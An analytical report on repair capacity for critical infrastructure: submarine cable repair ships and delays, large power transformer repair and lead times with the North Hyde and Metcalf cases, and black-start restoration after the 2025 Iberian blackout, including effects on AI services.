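The South Pacific's only cable repair ship, based in Fiji, covers about 60% of the Pacific Ocean and more than 100,000 kilometres of cable. It makes only about three repairs a year, so it is rarely busy with another fault. But its spares depot is in Samoa, about two days' sailing away, and the ship often has to queue there for a berth. The crew keeps some spares on board to avoid the trip. Constable says the operator is considering other sites for the depot, which could speed up repairs without adding another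 ship.

Large repair ships cannot work in less than about 10 to 12 metres of water, so repairs in shallower water need different equipment and the agreements exclude them. Most owners make no other arrangements until a cable breaks. In February 2023, a container ship dragged its anchor through four cables in less than 15 metres of water near Shantou, China. Because the repair company already had a list of suitable local vessels, it found a barge within hours. It had the barge on site in a week and restored all four cables within three weeks.

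### How long faults wait

Commencement time normally means the time until repair work starts, although ITU's report at one point defines it as ending when the ship mobilises. The report's two sets of figures from the ICPC's records appear to conflict.

- The yearly mean rose from under 20 days in 2012 to over 50 days in 2024.
- Across 3,053 repairs in 140 countries from 2007 to 2024, the median was 8.0 days and the mean was 22.7 days.

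The claim that the average wait for a cable repair worldwide is now 50 days needs some caution. The 50-day figure is the mean for one slow year, while the 22.7-day figure pools 18 years, most of them faster. Even so, the two figures do not fit a steady rise, because if the yearly mean had climbed evenly from just under 20 days to 50, the pooled mean would be closer to 30. Either most of the increase came in the last few years, or the two calculations cover different sets of repairs. Constable cites a third ICPC figure, from 2026, of 23 days on average between notification and the ship's departure.

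A minority of very long waits pulls the mean above the median. Half of the repairs began within 8 days, so the slower half must have averaged at least 37 days for the overall mean to reach 22.7 days. The longest delay that Bressie reported for 2024 was 947 days, which alone adds 4.6 days to the mean across that year's 204 repairs.

An owner with an ordinary fault can expect to wait about a week. A country with only one cable should also plan for the long waits, because one of them could leave it offline for months. ITU reports the trend only as a mean, which a few long waits could have raised sharply, so it does not show whether the typical repair has slowed.

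Some of the long waits may be deliberate. An owner who delays repairing a shunt fault until a ship is nearby adds to the average commencement time without causing an outage. ITU's averages do not separate these cases from those in which a cable was broken and no ship could reach it.

### Ships or permits?

ITU attributes the longer waits mainly to slow and complex permitting. It argues that the numbers of repairs and repair ships both stayed stable between 2012 and 2024, so neither explains the longer waits.

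The number of repairs has been stable, averaging 199 a year from 2013 to 2024 according to Panayamadam, even though the total length of cable grew by 77%, from about 1.0 to 1.8 million kilometres. Faults per kilometre have fallen by more than 40% since 2010. This is strong evidence that the growing network is not overwhelming the repair fleet.

Hardening cables appears to have reduced faults. In Digital Watch's *Anticipating and Mitigating Risks Along the Global Subsea Network* (2026), Andy Palmer-Felgate, who manages the ICPC's fault data, explains why faults have fallen so much in the North Sea and Irish Sea. Fishing gear digs up to 50 or 60 centimetres into the seabed, and owners now generally bury new cables at least a metre deep. They have also retired some fault-prone cables, warned approaching ships by radio or through the coast guard, and sued the owners of ships that caused damage.

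Even with a stable number of ships, one may not be available where a cable breaks. Palmer-Felgate says faults have shifted from Europe to Asia, but repair ships cannot easily change bases. About half of the world's repair capacity goes to a handful of problem cables. Older ships also spend more time in dry dock, and ITU estimates that this cuts their availability by 15 to 20%. ITU also calls the fleet insufficient for current demand. Bressie blames regulation for most of the increase in repair times, but also mentions a shortage of available ships in some regions.

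Ships do not seem busy enough for queues alone to explain a 50-day mean. Constable reports that repairs take up 40 to 50% of ship time in the Yokohama Zone and the private Asia Pacific agreement, and about 20% in the South Pacific. In the previous section's simple queue model, the average wait was only about a week even when ships worked in separate pairs and were busy half the time. Real waits would be longer if faults came in clusters or ships were away laying cable, but these figures are still evidence against a general shortage of ships in ordinary years.

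The countries that start repairs fastest have both easy permits and nearby ships, so their speed could come from either or both. ITU gives commencement times of 1.95 days for South Africa and 3.66 days for the United Kingdom, and both countries authorise repair ships in advance. British rules also let operators start emergency repairs at once and notify the authorities afterwards, according to Digital Watch's *Accelerating Cable Repairs* (2026). Each country has a repair ship close by, in Cape Town and in Portland on England's south coast.

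The UK's average repair time in 2024 was about 8 days, more than double the earlier figure of 3.66 days. If ITU calculated both averages the same way, repairs slowed even in a country where permits are easy to get, so something other than permits must be partly responsible.

The South Pacific is a better comparison because one agreement and one main ship serve the whole region. The ship mobilises in less than 7 days for Australia and New Zealand, 14 to 30 days for most Pacific island countries, and more than 60 days for Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. Australia requires only notification of repairs, while permits for Papua New Guinea's territorial waters take two to three weeks.

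Permits therefore appear to cause a good part of Papua New Guinea's delay, but even three weeks would not account for all of the difference between 30 days and more than 60. Permits also do not explain why most island countries wait longer than Australia, since the ship's operator says permits have little effect on repair schedules outside Papua New Guinea and the Solomon Islands. The crowded port in Samoa may be one reason. With only about three repairs a year in the region, a few unusual cases could also distort these averages.

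The 947-day case is the most dramatic evidence that permits delay repairs, but it is hard to check. Panayamadam dates it to 2023 and says regulation caused the entire delay, while Bressie gave the same figure for 2024 and did not name a cause. ICPC removes cable and operator names from its data and supplies its report on commencement times only on request, so outsiders cannot trace what happened. If Panayamadam is right, the case shows that a permit can hold up a repair for years, but not that permits cause most delays.

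Panayamadam also argues that access agreements and 72-hour emergency permits could cut repair times in the Asia-Pacific from 30 days to under 10 without new ships. The paper gives no calculation for the estimate, which would be plausible for countries where the paperwork takes weeks but could not apply to places ten days' sailing from the nearest ship.

The evidence suggests that permits are a major cause of delay in some countries, and that the location of ships and spares is a major cause in remote regions. It does not show that the world has too few repair ships for an ordinary year. Under the narrower definition of repair capacity, which leaves out permits, much of the delay is not due to a lack of capacity.

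### Tonga, Vietnam, West Africa and the Red Sea

Tonga is the clearest case of an outage lasting as long as the repair. A volcanic eruption in January 2022 broke its only international cable, leaving the country almost entirely offline for five weeks. ITU attributes the delay to Tonga's remoteness, the limited availability of ships and dangerous conditions. Full restoration, including the domestic cable between the islands, took almost 18 months, according to Nikolich and Gallo. More repair capacity nearby would have shortened the outage, and a second international cable on a separate route might have prevented most of it.

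Vietnam had more cables, but five of its international cables were damaged within a short period around February 2023, and full restoration took nine months. The country stayed online with reduced capacity, partly because it also has land connections to its neighbours. Nikolich and Gallo use the case to show how several faults can lengthen the wait for repair ships, but they do not say how much of the nine months was spent waiting for ships, permits or parts. Four cables off Shantou broke in the same month and were back in service within three weeks. The repairers there had a barge ready and worked on only one stretch of coast, so the comparison shows how preparation can speed up repairs but does not explain Vietnam's delay.

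In March 2024 four cables (WACS, MainOne, ACE and SAT-3) failed off Côte d'Ivoire, disrupting internet service in about a dozen African countries. The repairs took several weeks, probably in part because ships had to travel so far. ITU says a fault off West Africa may take 12 to 18 days to address, compared with 3 to 5 days in the North Atlantic, mainly because of the distance. Permits may also have delayed the repairs. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, a senior South African communications official, told the panel with Palmer-Felgate that African countries have no common approach to the rules, taxes and import duties that affect repairs.

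Access was a bigger problem in the Red Sea, where the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, were attacking ships. HGC Global Communications, a Hong Kong carrier, estimated that cuts to four cables there in early 2024 affected about a quarter of the traffic through the region. One African telecoms company said in March that approvals for its repair could take up to eight weeks. ITU says the repairs ended in July, although the news article it cites announced their completion on 25 June. By either date, the outage lasted four months or more, while a repair typically takes less than three weeks.

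Several Red Sea cables broke again in September 2025. Panayamadam says only one repair ship was available nearby, so a shortage of ships may have limited repairs more this time. An estimate in Gulf News' *Red Sea cable cuts* put the repair time at weeks to a few months. Most traffic could take other routes. Microsoft warned customers of its Azure cloud service of longer delays on traffic through the Middle East, but said it had rerouted the traffic without interrupting it. Redundancy mattered more than repair speed for most internet users in these events.

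### Chinese-controlled ships, flags and war risk

Three companies supply the Yokohama Zone's ships: Japan's KDDI Cableships, South Korea's KTS, and Shanghai-based S.B. Submarine Systems. The Shanghai company's majority owner is China Communications Services, whose controlling shareholder is the state-owned China Telecommunications Corporation. S.B. Submarine Systems has repaired cables owned by Google and Meta, and US officials have raised security concerns about relying on it.

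Nikolich and Gallo base their warning about a conflict over Taiwan on this company's role in the Yokohama Zone. The zone covers East Asia and part of the central Pacific, and several other agreements serve the rest of the ocean. Nikolich and Gallo therefore overstate the zone's reach when they describe it as the coordinator of repairs in the Pacific.

A rough calculation suggests that the zone could cope without the Chinese company, S.B. Submarine Systems, in peacetime. The zone has the equivalent of two full-time ships, and if repairs take up 40 to 50% of their time, there is enough work for at most one. If each company provides one of the zone's three ships, the two left after S.B. Submarine Systems withdrew could handle the usual work if they were contracted for the full year, and neighbouring zones could help. But these ships might not get permission to work in Chinese waters, so repairs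 to cables that land in China could still be delayed.

In a war, deliberate damage could produce many more faults than usual, and fewer ships would be able to reach them. A ship must follow the laws of its flag state, the country that registers it. In peacetime the flag mostly matters for cabotage rules, which restrict foreign ships from working in a country's waters, and Malaysia has permanently exempted foreign cable ships from its rules. In wartime the flag state might forbid a ship to sail or take it over for military use, and an enemy might target the ship.

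A lack of insurance can also keep repair ships away. Private insurers exclude the Red Sea and the South China Sea, according to Panayamadam, so owners who send a ship there bear the whole risk themselves. A repair company might therefore refuse a job even if it has a free ship, a trained crew, the right cable and a valid permit. This means the usual counts of repair ships overstate how many would be available in a war. The United States has had no government-operated repair ship to send instead since the navy retired its own in 2025.

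### What a lost cable does to AI

The accounts of these outages do not measure AI services separately, so the effects on AI must be inferred mainly from how AI services use networks. A cable break matters most to an AI service when its users, data or backup computers are on the other side of the break.

A question to a chatbot and its answer usually contain only a few kilobytes of text, so they need far less capacity than video. A detour of 10,000 kilometres in each direction adds about 0.1 seconds to the round trip, which few people would notice when the answer takes several seconds. A voice assistant would feel slower, and an AI agent that makes 500 calls in a row to a distant database would take 50 seconds longer. Congestion on the remaining cables could cause much longer delays, and users in a country with no connection left would lose access to any model that runs abroad.

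Large data transfers are more sensitive to lost capacity. Copying a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data between continents takes about 22 hours at 100 gigabits per second. If a cable break leaves the data's owner with a quarter of that capacity, the copy takes almost four days. The owner can sometimes postpone the transfer or ship the data on disks, but a project that needs the data immediately has to wait.

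Cable faults may also weaken failover, which means switching work to another site when one fails. A company might plan to serve European users from the United States if its European data centre shuts down. To switch, it would need spare cable capacity and recent copies of the users' data there. Users can go weeks without noticing a cable fault, but if the data centre fails before the cable is repaired, the company can be left without enough capacity. Large cloud companies have some protection because they own or rent capacity on many routes. Constable says Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft account for more than two-thirds of internet traffic, and that new cables increasingly connect data centres rather than centres of population.

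When a submarine cable breaks, training a model at one site mostly continues as normal, because the accelerators exchange their results over the data centre's own network and the training data is usually already in local storage. The break would interrupt training only if the run used sites on both sides of the sea, streamed its data from abroad, or depended on staff who could no longer connect.

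## Repairing and replacing large power transformers

An AI training run can continue through most submarine cable breaks, but it stops without electricity. Large data centres usually draw power from the high-voltage grid through transformers, which lower the voltage for local equipment. A large power transformer is usually rated at 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more, and 100 MVA is enough for a load of up to about 100 megawatts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*, less than 3% of transformers in the United States are high-voltage, but they carry 60–70% of the country's electricity.

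A basic transformer has two coils of copper, called windings, around a steel core. Alternating current in one winding creates a changing magnetic field in the core, and the field creates a voltage in the other winding. The ratio of the voltages (V) equals the ratio of the number of turns in each winding (N):

V₂ / V₁ = N₂ / N₁

A transformer that lowers 275,000 volts to 66,000 has about 240 turns of wire on the low-voltage side for every 1,000 on the high-voltage side. Grids use high voltages because they can then deliver the same power with less current. At 275,000 volts, a line carries about a quarter of the current it would need at 66,000 and loses about 6% as much energy to heat.

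### Which faults engineers can repair on site

The core and windings sit in a steel tank full of oil, which insulates them and carries their heat to radiators outside. The table lists the main parts and the usual remedies.

| Part | What it does | How it fails | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiators | Cool the oil | Leaks, blockages | Patch or replace on site |
| Oil | Insulates and cools | Moisture, dirt, dissolved gas | Dry, filter or replace on site |
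| Bushings | Carry current through the tank wall | Moisture, cracks | Replace on site |
| Tap changer | Adjusts the number of turns in use to keep the voltage steady | Worn contacts | Usually repair on site |
| Windings | Carry the current | Short circuits through old, damp or crushed insulation | Rewind in a factory, or replace the transformer |
| Core | Carries the magnetic field | Overheating where insulation between steel sheets fails | Usually a factory repair, or replace the transformer |

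Winding repairs usually need a factory because workers have to lift out the core and windings with a heavy crane, rebuild them in a clean hall and dry them again. The owner also has to move the transformer there and back. Replacement makes more sense if a fire has destroyed several parts, or if the repair would cost nearly as much as a new unit.

Even an on-site repair can take months if the part is not in stock. Manufacturers usually make each high-voltage bushing for a particular transformer, and an industry source quoted in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) put the lead time at up to five months. A failed bushing can set fire to the oil and destroy the transformer.

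### From order to commissioning

A utility usually asks several manufacturers to bid for a new transformer. The utility first has to approve each manufacturer by auditing its factory and quality controls, which can take several years. A utility that has approved only a few manufacturers will therefore have few choices in an emergency.

The winning manufacturer then designs the transformer, balancing the cost of materials against energy losses and the limits of its factory and the transport route. Workers stack thin sheets of steel to build the core, wind the copper conductors and fit the windings around the core. They then dry the assembly, because moisture weakens the insulation. The tank has to be ready before drying ends, or the core and windings will absorb moisture again. After final assembly, engineers test the transformer's voltage ratio, power rating and impedance (its opposition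 to alternating current).

The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which magnetises easily in one direction. A transformer rated at 300 to 500 MVA takes about 77 to 100 tonnes of it. The Department of Energy counted only two American producers in 2013, and only one of them made the high-permeability, laser-treated grade used in the most efficient cores. China produced 35% of the world's supply in 2009 but accounted for only 2% of exports in 2012. The United States has continued to depend on imports. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, a US government advisory council, called reliance on foreign transformers and electrical steel a significant national security risk.

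Large transformers weigh between about 100 and 370 tonnes, while US railways normally carry loads of at most about 90 tonnes. Workers therefore remove the oil, radiators and bushings before moving one. Many transformers travel on Schnabel cars, rail wagons that hold the load between two halves, but North America had only about 30 in 2014. A road journey needs a permit from every state on the route, and officials may have to inspect bridges first.

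At the site, engineers reassemble the transformer, fill it with oil and test it again before connecting it. Mistakes at this stage can be serious. In 2015, a commissioning error led to a fire on a new transformer at Willesden in London, according to the *North Hyde Review* (2025) by NESO, Britain's electricity system operator.

A utility can rarely borrow a transformer from another site instead. Manufacturers build only about 1.3 transformers per design, according to an industry source quoted by the Department of Energy. A substitute needs suitable voltages and enough capacity, and it has to fit the site's foundations and connections. If it shares the load with another transformer, their impedances must also match, or one will carry too much current. The earlier calculation that 100 transformers could share four spares applies only if the transformers are interchangeable. At 1.3 units per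 design, 100 transformers would have about 77 designs, so many owners would need more spares or spares built to fit several sites.

### How long a new transformer takes

Distribution transformers, which serve homes and buildings, are much easier to get than large ones. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie surveys lead times by equipment type, counting from the day the supplier receives the order.

| Type | What it does | Lead time |
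|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Lowers the voltage for homes and buildings | Over 100 weeks at the 2023 peak, shorter since |
| Substation power | Lowers the voltage for local grids and large users | 128 weeks on average, second quarter of 2025 |
| Generator step-up | Raises a power plant's voltage for transmission | 144 weeks on average, second quarter of 2025 |

The distribution figure comes from CWIEME Berlin, a trade fair for electrical manufacturing. The other two are Wood Mackenzie averages reported in POWER's *Transformers in 2026*. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the Connection* (2025) gives 143 weeks for step-up units and reports that the average for power transformers had fallen 10 weeks from the previous quarter.

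Distribution transformers also show how stockpiles can shorten a queue. Utilities bought large numbers of pole-top units in 2022 and 2023, which later reduced orders and let factories catch up, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. Pad-mount units, the ground-level cabinets that data centres also use, had a lead time of about 75 weeks, and it was rising. Stockpiling large transformers would be far harder because each costs millions of dollars and fits fewer sites.

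In 2026, the research company Rystad Energy put lead times for large transformers (100 MVA or more) at over 24 months in Europe and North America, and at three to six years in some cases, according to Power Peak Digest. Lead times seemed to have largely stopped rising over the previous year. In its *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, Rystad Energy expected factories with nearly 200 GVA (200,000 MVA) of new capacity to open in 2026.

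Most of the increase in lead times since 2010 probably comes from waiting for a factory slot or materials. In 2010, American buyers waited 5 to 12 months for a large transformer made in the United States and 6 to 16 months for an imported one, according to the Department of Energy. The 2025 average was 128 weeks, or about 29 months, which is at least 13 months longer. The figures may cover different mixes of sizes, but the time needed to build a transformer is unlikely to have grown by more than a year.

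Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that there is no shortage. He said he could deliver a standard substation transformer within 12 to 14 months, and blamed longer waits on utilities' approval rules and closed lists of suppliers. He counts from the customer's approval of the engineering drawings, while Wood Mackenzie counts from the order, so the gap between their figures is smaller than it looks. Tarver also earns a margin on each sale. But his argument is plausible for utilities that have approved only a few manufacturers, and if he is right, some of them could shorten their wait without new factories.

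### Data centres and utilities in the same queue

US demand for substation power transformers rose by 116% between 2019 and 2025, and demand for step-up transformers by 274%, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints*. Data centres need substation transformers to connect to the grid, and step-up transformers if they build large power plants of their own. Making a replacement for a utility's failed transformer takes the same core steel, skilled workers and factory slots.

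Data centres are only one cause of the increase. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* attributes the surge in orders for step-up transformers to renewable energy projects, each of which needs at least one. New factories, electric vehicles and the replacement of old equipment also add to demand. None of these sources estimates how much of the wait is due to data centres.

New projects have an advantage over emergency replacements because developers can order years ahead. ESS News reports that some firms pay a premium for production slots before they have chosen a site. A utility cannot predict which transformer will fail, so without a spare or a reserved slot, it joins the queue after the failure.

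Little's law gives a rough idea of the effect. A factory that completes 40 transformers a year and has a lead time of 128 weeks has about 98 on order (40 × 128/52). If data-centre developers reserve 20 more slots, the next customer will wait about six months longer. If the factory gave priority to one emergency replacement a year, each ordinary customer would wait only about three weeks longer, because two or three emergency orders would go ahead of theirs, each taking about nine days of factory capacity. The emergency replacement would still need design, materials and construction, but it would avoid most of the queue. How factories prioritise orders may therefore matter as much to the owner of a failed transformer as the total number of slots.

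The Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), which oversees grid reliability in central North America, rates equipment shortages as a high risk. MRO's *Material and Equipment Unavailability* warns that long lead times make it harder for utilities to replace failed equipment quickly. It says lead times for large substation transformers rose from one or two years before 2020 to more than five years in 2024, and that some critical components take seven years or more. These figures are much higher than Wood Mackenzie's averages. The largest units take longest, which may explain part of the difference, but MRO does not say how it estimated the lead times.

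MRO blames large data centres for most of the new competition, and says they compete for expert labour as well as equipment. Even a utility with a spare transformer could have to wait if the engineers who would install or repair its equipment are building a data centre. MRO also points out a gap in the US reliability standards, which require utilities to assess the effects of lead times longer than a year but not to have a firm solution.

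### North Hyde, March 2025

North Hyde, a substation in west London, had three large transformers in March 2025. Two normally carried the load and the third was on standby. At 23:21 on 20 March, one of the working transformers failed and caught fire. The standby unit took over at once, and no customers lost power.

The fire then damaged the other working transformer, which stood close by, and its protection system disconnected it 28 minutes later. The standby unit was over 30 metres away and undamaged, but it also lost its supply because it shared a circuit with the second transformer. More than 71,000 customers lost power, including part of Heathrow Airport.

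Rerouting restored power to most customers long before any repair. Within an hour, the local network company had reconnected about 42,000 customers through other substations. By 04:00 those connections had no spare capacity, and 4,868 of the company's household customers were still without power. At 09:49, engineers used a link from the nearby Iver substation to restore part of North Hyde. The company's last households had power back by 12:24, and the 4,736 customers of smaller independent networks in the area had it by 15:00.

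Safety precautions slowed the work more than missing parts did. Engineers had to isolate equipment at several places before firefighters could enter, and firefighting did not begin until 05:36. The undamaged standby transformer stayed off until 00:55 on 22 March, about 25 hours after the outage began.

Heathrow still had power at two of its three supply points, but its internal network could not switch between them automatically. Engineers reconnected the affected areas by hand and finished at 14:23 on 21 March. The airport had expected this work to take 10 to 12 hours. Faster switching inside Heathrow would have shortened its closure more than a new transformer at North Hyde would have.

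Three data centres, owned by Ark, Virtus and CyrusOne, kept running on their own generators. The network company asked them to stay disconnected or draw no more than 1 megawatt each until the standby transformer was back. They therefore relied mostly on generators for about 25 hours, whereas alternative routes restored power to the last households after about 15.

NESO concluded that moisture in a bushing had most likely caused the failure. A test in July 2018 had found moisture at a level that the transformer's owner, National Grid Electricity Transmission, defined in its guidance as "an imminent fault". The guidance called for the transformer to stay out of service until engineers replaced the bushing or took other precautions. They did neither, and the missed on-site repair probably led to the loss of the whole transformer.

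Routine maintenance was overdue as well. National Grid postponed it four times:

- In 2021 it gave priority to riskier equipment elsewhere.
- In 2022 another transformer at North Hyde had a problem.
- In 2024 a defect at Iver meant North Hyde had to stay in service.
- It moved work planned for May 2025 to November to make better use of its resources.

Two of the delays came from competing demands on staff and other resources, and two from a lack of spare capacity on the grid. Routine maintenance did not include testing the bushing oil, so maintenance might not have prevented the fire, but NESO says it would have given engineers a chance to test the oil. In May 2025, 108 of National Grid's 805 transformers were overdue for maintenance, which was within its limit of 15%.

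The energy regulator, Ofgem, opened an enforcement investigation into National Grid in July and ordered an independent audit of the company's critical assets (Ofgem, 2025). National Grid replied that such events were rare and that it had begun reviewing its oil sampling and fire risks.

As of June 2025, National Grid planned to return the less damaged transformer to service that summer and install a replacement for the destroyed one by early 2026. The planned replacement time was less than half Wood Mackenzie's 128-week average. NESO does not explain how National Grid could get a transformer so quickly. National Grid may have had a spare, an order already under way or a reserved factory slot.

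### Metcalf, April 2013

In April 2013, an attack on Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation in California damaged 17 transformers and caused the loss of 52,000 gallons (about 200,000 litres) of oil, according to *PG&E Metcalf Incident and Substation Security* (Fugere, 2014). No customers lost power. POWER reported at the time that the state's grid operator asked people to use less electricity while equipment was out of service, and expected the cleanup alone to take several weeks.

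According to *Incident Investigation Report* (Cho, 2013), written for the state regulator, the damage was mainly to radiators and oil tanks. The utility disconnected all eleven transformers in the highest-voltage part of the substation to prevent further damage. This probably protected their windings, which can overheat quickly without oil. Engineers then repaired the damaged equipment.

Cho put the damage, which included several circuit breakers, at $15.4 million. The lowest price the Department of Energy lists for a large transmission transformer in 2011 is $2 million, so 17 new ones would have cost at least $34 million before transport and installation. They would also have needed 17 factory slots. Metcalf shows that a utility can avoid long manufacturing delays even when many transformers are damaged, if the cores and windings survive. It provides little evidence of how a utility would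 cope with losing 17 transformers completely.

### Is this a repair shortage or a manufacturing shortage?

An outage lasts as long as the lead time for a new transformer only if the old one cannot be repaired, the owner has no compatible spare and the site has no other source of power. GAO's *Electricity Grid* (2023) found that the cost of buying and moving large transformers prevents some utilities from keeping spares. Utilities could lower that cost by sharing spares.

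North Hyde, Metcalf and a fire at San Francisco's Mission substation did not meet these conditions. The Mission fire left about 130,000 customers without power on a Saturday afternoon. By 9:30 that evening, crews had reconnected about 70% of them by routing power around the damaged equipment, according to *How Experience and Skill Guided 1245 Members Through the SF Mission Substation* (2026), an account by the electrical workers' union IBEW 1245. Manufacturing lead times did not determine how long most customers were without power in any of these cases.

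All three substations were in or near large cities, where grids have many alternative routes. Rerouting would be less useful for a remote site or a very large data centre. The North Hyde outage disconnected 96 MVA of demand from the transmission grid, and the remaining routes could not supply everyone at first. An AI data centre that uses 1,000 megawatts needs about ten times as much, and nearby substations are unlikely to have that much spare capacity. Its operator would need its own second transformer, or generators that can run for months.

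A mobile transformer, which travels on a trailer, can sometimes restore part of the supply. Weight limits its size. The lightest large transformer in the Department of Energy's list is rated at 75 MVA and weighs about 100 tonnes, so mobile units are generally better suited to smaller substations. A data centre that normally uses 200 megawatts could run roughly a quarter of its load on a 50 MVA unit, if it could get one and the voltages matched.

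ESS News reports that some companies are refurbishing old transformers to use during the long wait for new ones. This avoids the need for a complete new core, but rewinding still takes copper, insulation and skilled workers. A shortage of those workers would slow both factories and repair shops.

Long lead times matter even when a transformer failure doesn't cut off power, because the site has less redundancy until the replacement arrives. Suppose a data centre has two transformers, either of which can carry the full load, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. After one fails, the chance that the other fails before a replacement arrives is about 2.4% with a 128-week lead time, 1% with a one-year lead time and less than 0.1% if a spare is ready in four weeks. These figures assume that failures are independent, which was not the case at North Hyde. One fire there affected both working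 transformers, and the second went out of service within half an hour, too soon for any spare to help.

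## Restoring a power grid after a blackout

A blackout can cut off a whole country, whereas the North Hyde fire cut off only part of one city. Even if every transformer still works, operators cannot simply switch a stopped grid back on. After the Iberian blackout of April 2025, they had to restart an almost entirely intact grid, and they restored nearly all demand in under 19 hours. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, crews had to rebuild much of Puerto Rico's grid, which took almost 11 months. Repair capacity matters far more when crews must rebuild a grid than when operators only need to restart it.

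### How a black start works

Most power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal plant has to run pumps, fans and control systems before it can generate anything, and it normally draws that power from the grid. A black start restarts a dead grid using generators that need no outside electricity. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this, since water pressure turns the turbine and a battery or small diesel generator can open the gates. Some gas turbines can also start without grid power, using a diesel engine.

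The operator uses the first plant to energise a line to a larger plant, which can then start its own pumps and fans. A long line with little load on it tends to raise the voltage, sometimes enough for protection systems to disconnect the line. Operators limit the rise by energising short stretches at a time or by connecting reactors, which are coils that lower the voltage.

Generators also need something to supply, because many cannot run steadily at very low output. The operator therefore connects a few districts early on, which creates an island, a small area with its own generation and demand. Inside an island, generation has to match demand almost exactly from one second to the next. If demand is higher, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. The initial rate of fall is

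rate of fall = ΔP × f / (2 × H × S)

where ΔP is the shortfall in megawatts, f is the normal frequency (50 hertz in Europe), S is the total rating of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply their full output.

Suppose an island has 500 MVA of generators and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds. If the operator connects a district that uses 25 megawatts, the frequency starts to fall by about 0.3 hertz a second, and the generators have a few seconds to raise their output. A 100-megawatt load would make it fall by 1.25 hertz a second. The frequency would drop from 50 to 48 hertz in 1.6 seconds, probably too soon for the generators to raise their output enough. On a grid with 300,000 MVA of generators, the same load would make the frequency fall by only 0.002 hertz a second.

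A common rule of thumb in American restoration plans is to add demand equal to no more than about 5% of the running generating capacity at once. The operator can't be sure how much power a district will draw, because after several hours without electricity its refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners all start together and can push demand well above its usual level. Engineers call this cold load pickup.

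To join two islands, operators adjust their generators until the voltage, frequency and timing of the current match on both sides of an open switch, then close the switch. A mismatch could disconnect both islands, and the operators would have to start again. Each successful connection makes the next one easier, because a larger island can tolerate a bigger mismatch. So reconnecting the second half of the customers can go faster than reconnecting the first few.

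If a neighbouring country still has power, the operator can instead restore the grid from the border inwards. The neighbour's grid holds the frequency steady, which avoids much of the difficulty of running a small island. Engineers call this top-down restoration, while a black start is called bottom-up restoration.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a chain reaction caused by high voltage. Protection systems disconnected generators as the voltage rose. Many of those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them pushed it higher and triggered more disconnections. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal 5,900, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025).

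The table combines the chronology in ENTSO-E (2025) with details from Power Peak Digest, PAC World's *Spain/Portugal blackout*, the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025), and *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025).

| Time | Spain | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| 12:33 | Collapse | Collapse |
| 12:35–12:43 | | Operator asks two plants for a black start |
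| 12:44 | First line from France back in use | |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco back in use | |
| 13:35 | Second link from France back in use | |
| 15:30 | Eight islands running | |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | | The two plants start and form two islands |
| 18:36 | First line to Portugal back in use | Supply arrives from Spain |
| 23:00 | About 51% of demand restored | |
| 00:22 | | Transmission grid restored |
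| About 04:00 | Transmission grid restored | |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of demand restored | |

Spain relied first on its neighbours and then on its own black-start plants, while Portugal began with its own plants and later used the links to Spain (Gouverneur, 2025, *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*). France supplied up to 2,000 megawatts and Morocco 900, according to Linnert and colleagues. These imports equalled only about 11% of the demand Spain had lost, so much of their benefit probably came from providing a steady frequency and power to start other plants. Spanish gas plants then raised their output to about 12,000 megawatts, from around 5,000 before the blackout, and hydroelectric plants supplied much of the rest. The four nuclear units that had been running shut down safely and did not help restore the grid.

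Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded only after failed attempts, one about 3.5 hours after the operator's request and the other about 4.75 hours after. In Spain, black starts failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and several other areas, and operators had to supply those areas from neighbouring zones, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

Spain had its first live substation within ten minutes, but Portugal finished restoring its transmission grid more than three hours before Spain did, most likely because it had less than a quarter as much demand to restore. By the evening, Portugal also had Spain's help.

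### Why it took hours

*Comité de análisis 28A*, the report of the Spanish government's inquiry, found that several plants required to start on their own could not do so stably. They joined the grid only after power reached them from elsewhere, which delayed restoring the network that other plants needed. Power Magazine adds that solar and wind farms that operators could not control made some isolated sections of the grid unstable, and that distribution companies and power plants lost voice communications.

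Restoring power to a substation did not always restore it to customers. By 23:00, 70% of Spain's transmission substations were live, but operators had restored only about half of demand. Comité de análisis 28A reports that several distribution companies could not operate some of their substations remotely, even after power returned. They had to send staff to close the switches by hand, and poor communications between the staff and the control centres caused further delay. Restoration also took longer in thinly populated areas, where the same demand is spread over more substations.

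The Iberian blackout took more than 30,000 megawatts of demand offline, but none of the delays described here came from waiting for a transformer or other major replacement. This is evidence against a simple form of the repair claim, in which a scarce crew, ship or spare part determines how long every long disruption lasts.

Broken equipment mattered little, as one small repair helps to show. At 21:39, a faulty circuit breaker stopped operators from connecting a second line between Cartelle in Spain and Lindoso in Portugal. They connected it at 02:37, after engineers had fixed the problem. By then Portugal's transmission grid had been back for more than two hours, because other lines had carried the power.

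The case still gives the repair claim some support. More staff near the substations would probably have reconnected some customers sooner, and crews count as repair capacity even under the narrower definition. The inquiry did not report how many hours the crews' journeys added, and working remote controls would have made many of those journeys unnecessary.

Self-starting power plants are harder to classify. They are scarce, and their failure lengthened the blackout, but they did not repair anything. Calling them repair capacity would make the claim almost impossible to disprove. Restarting an intact grid needs its own kind of preparation, most of which has to happen before the blackout.

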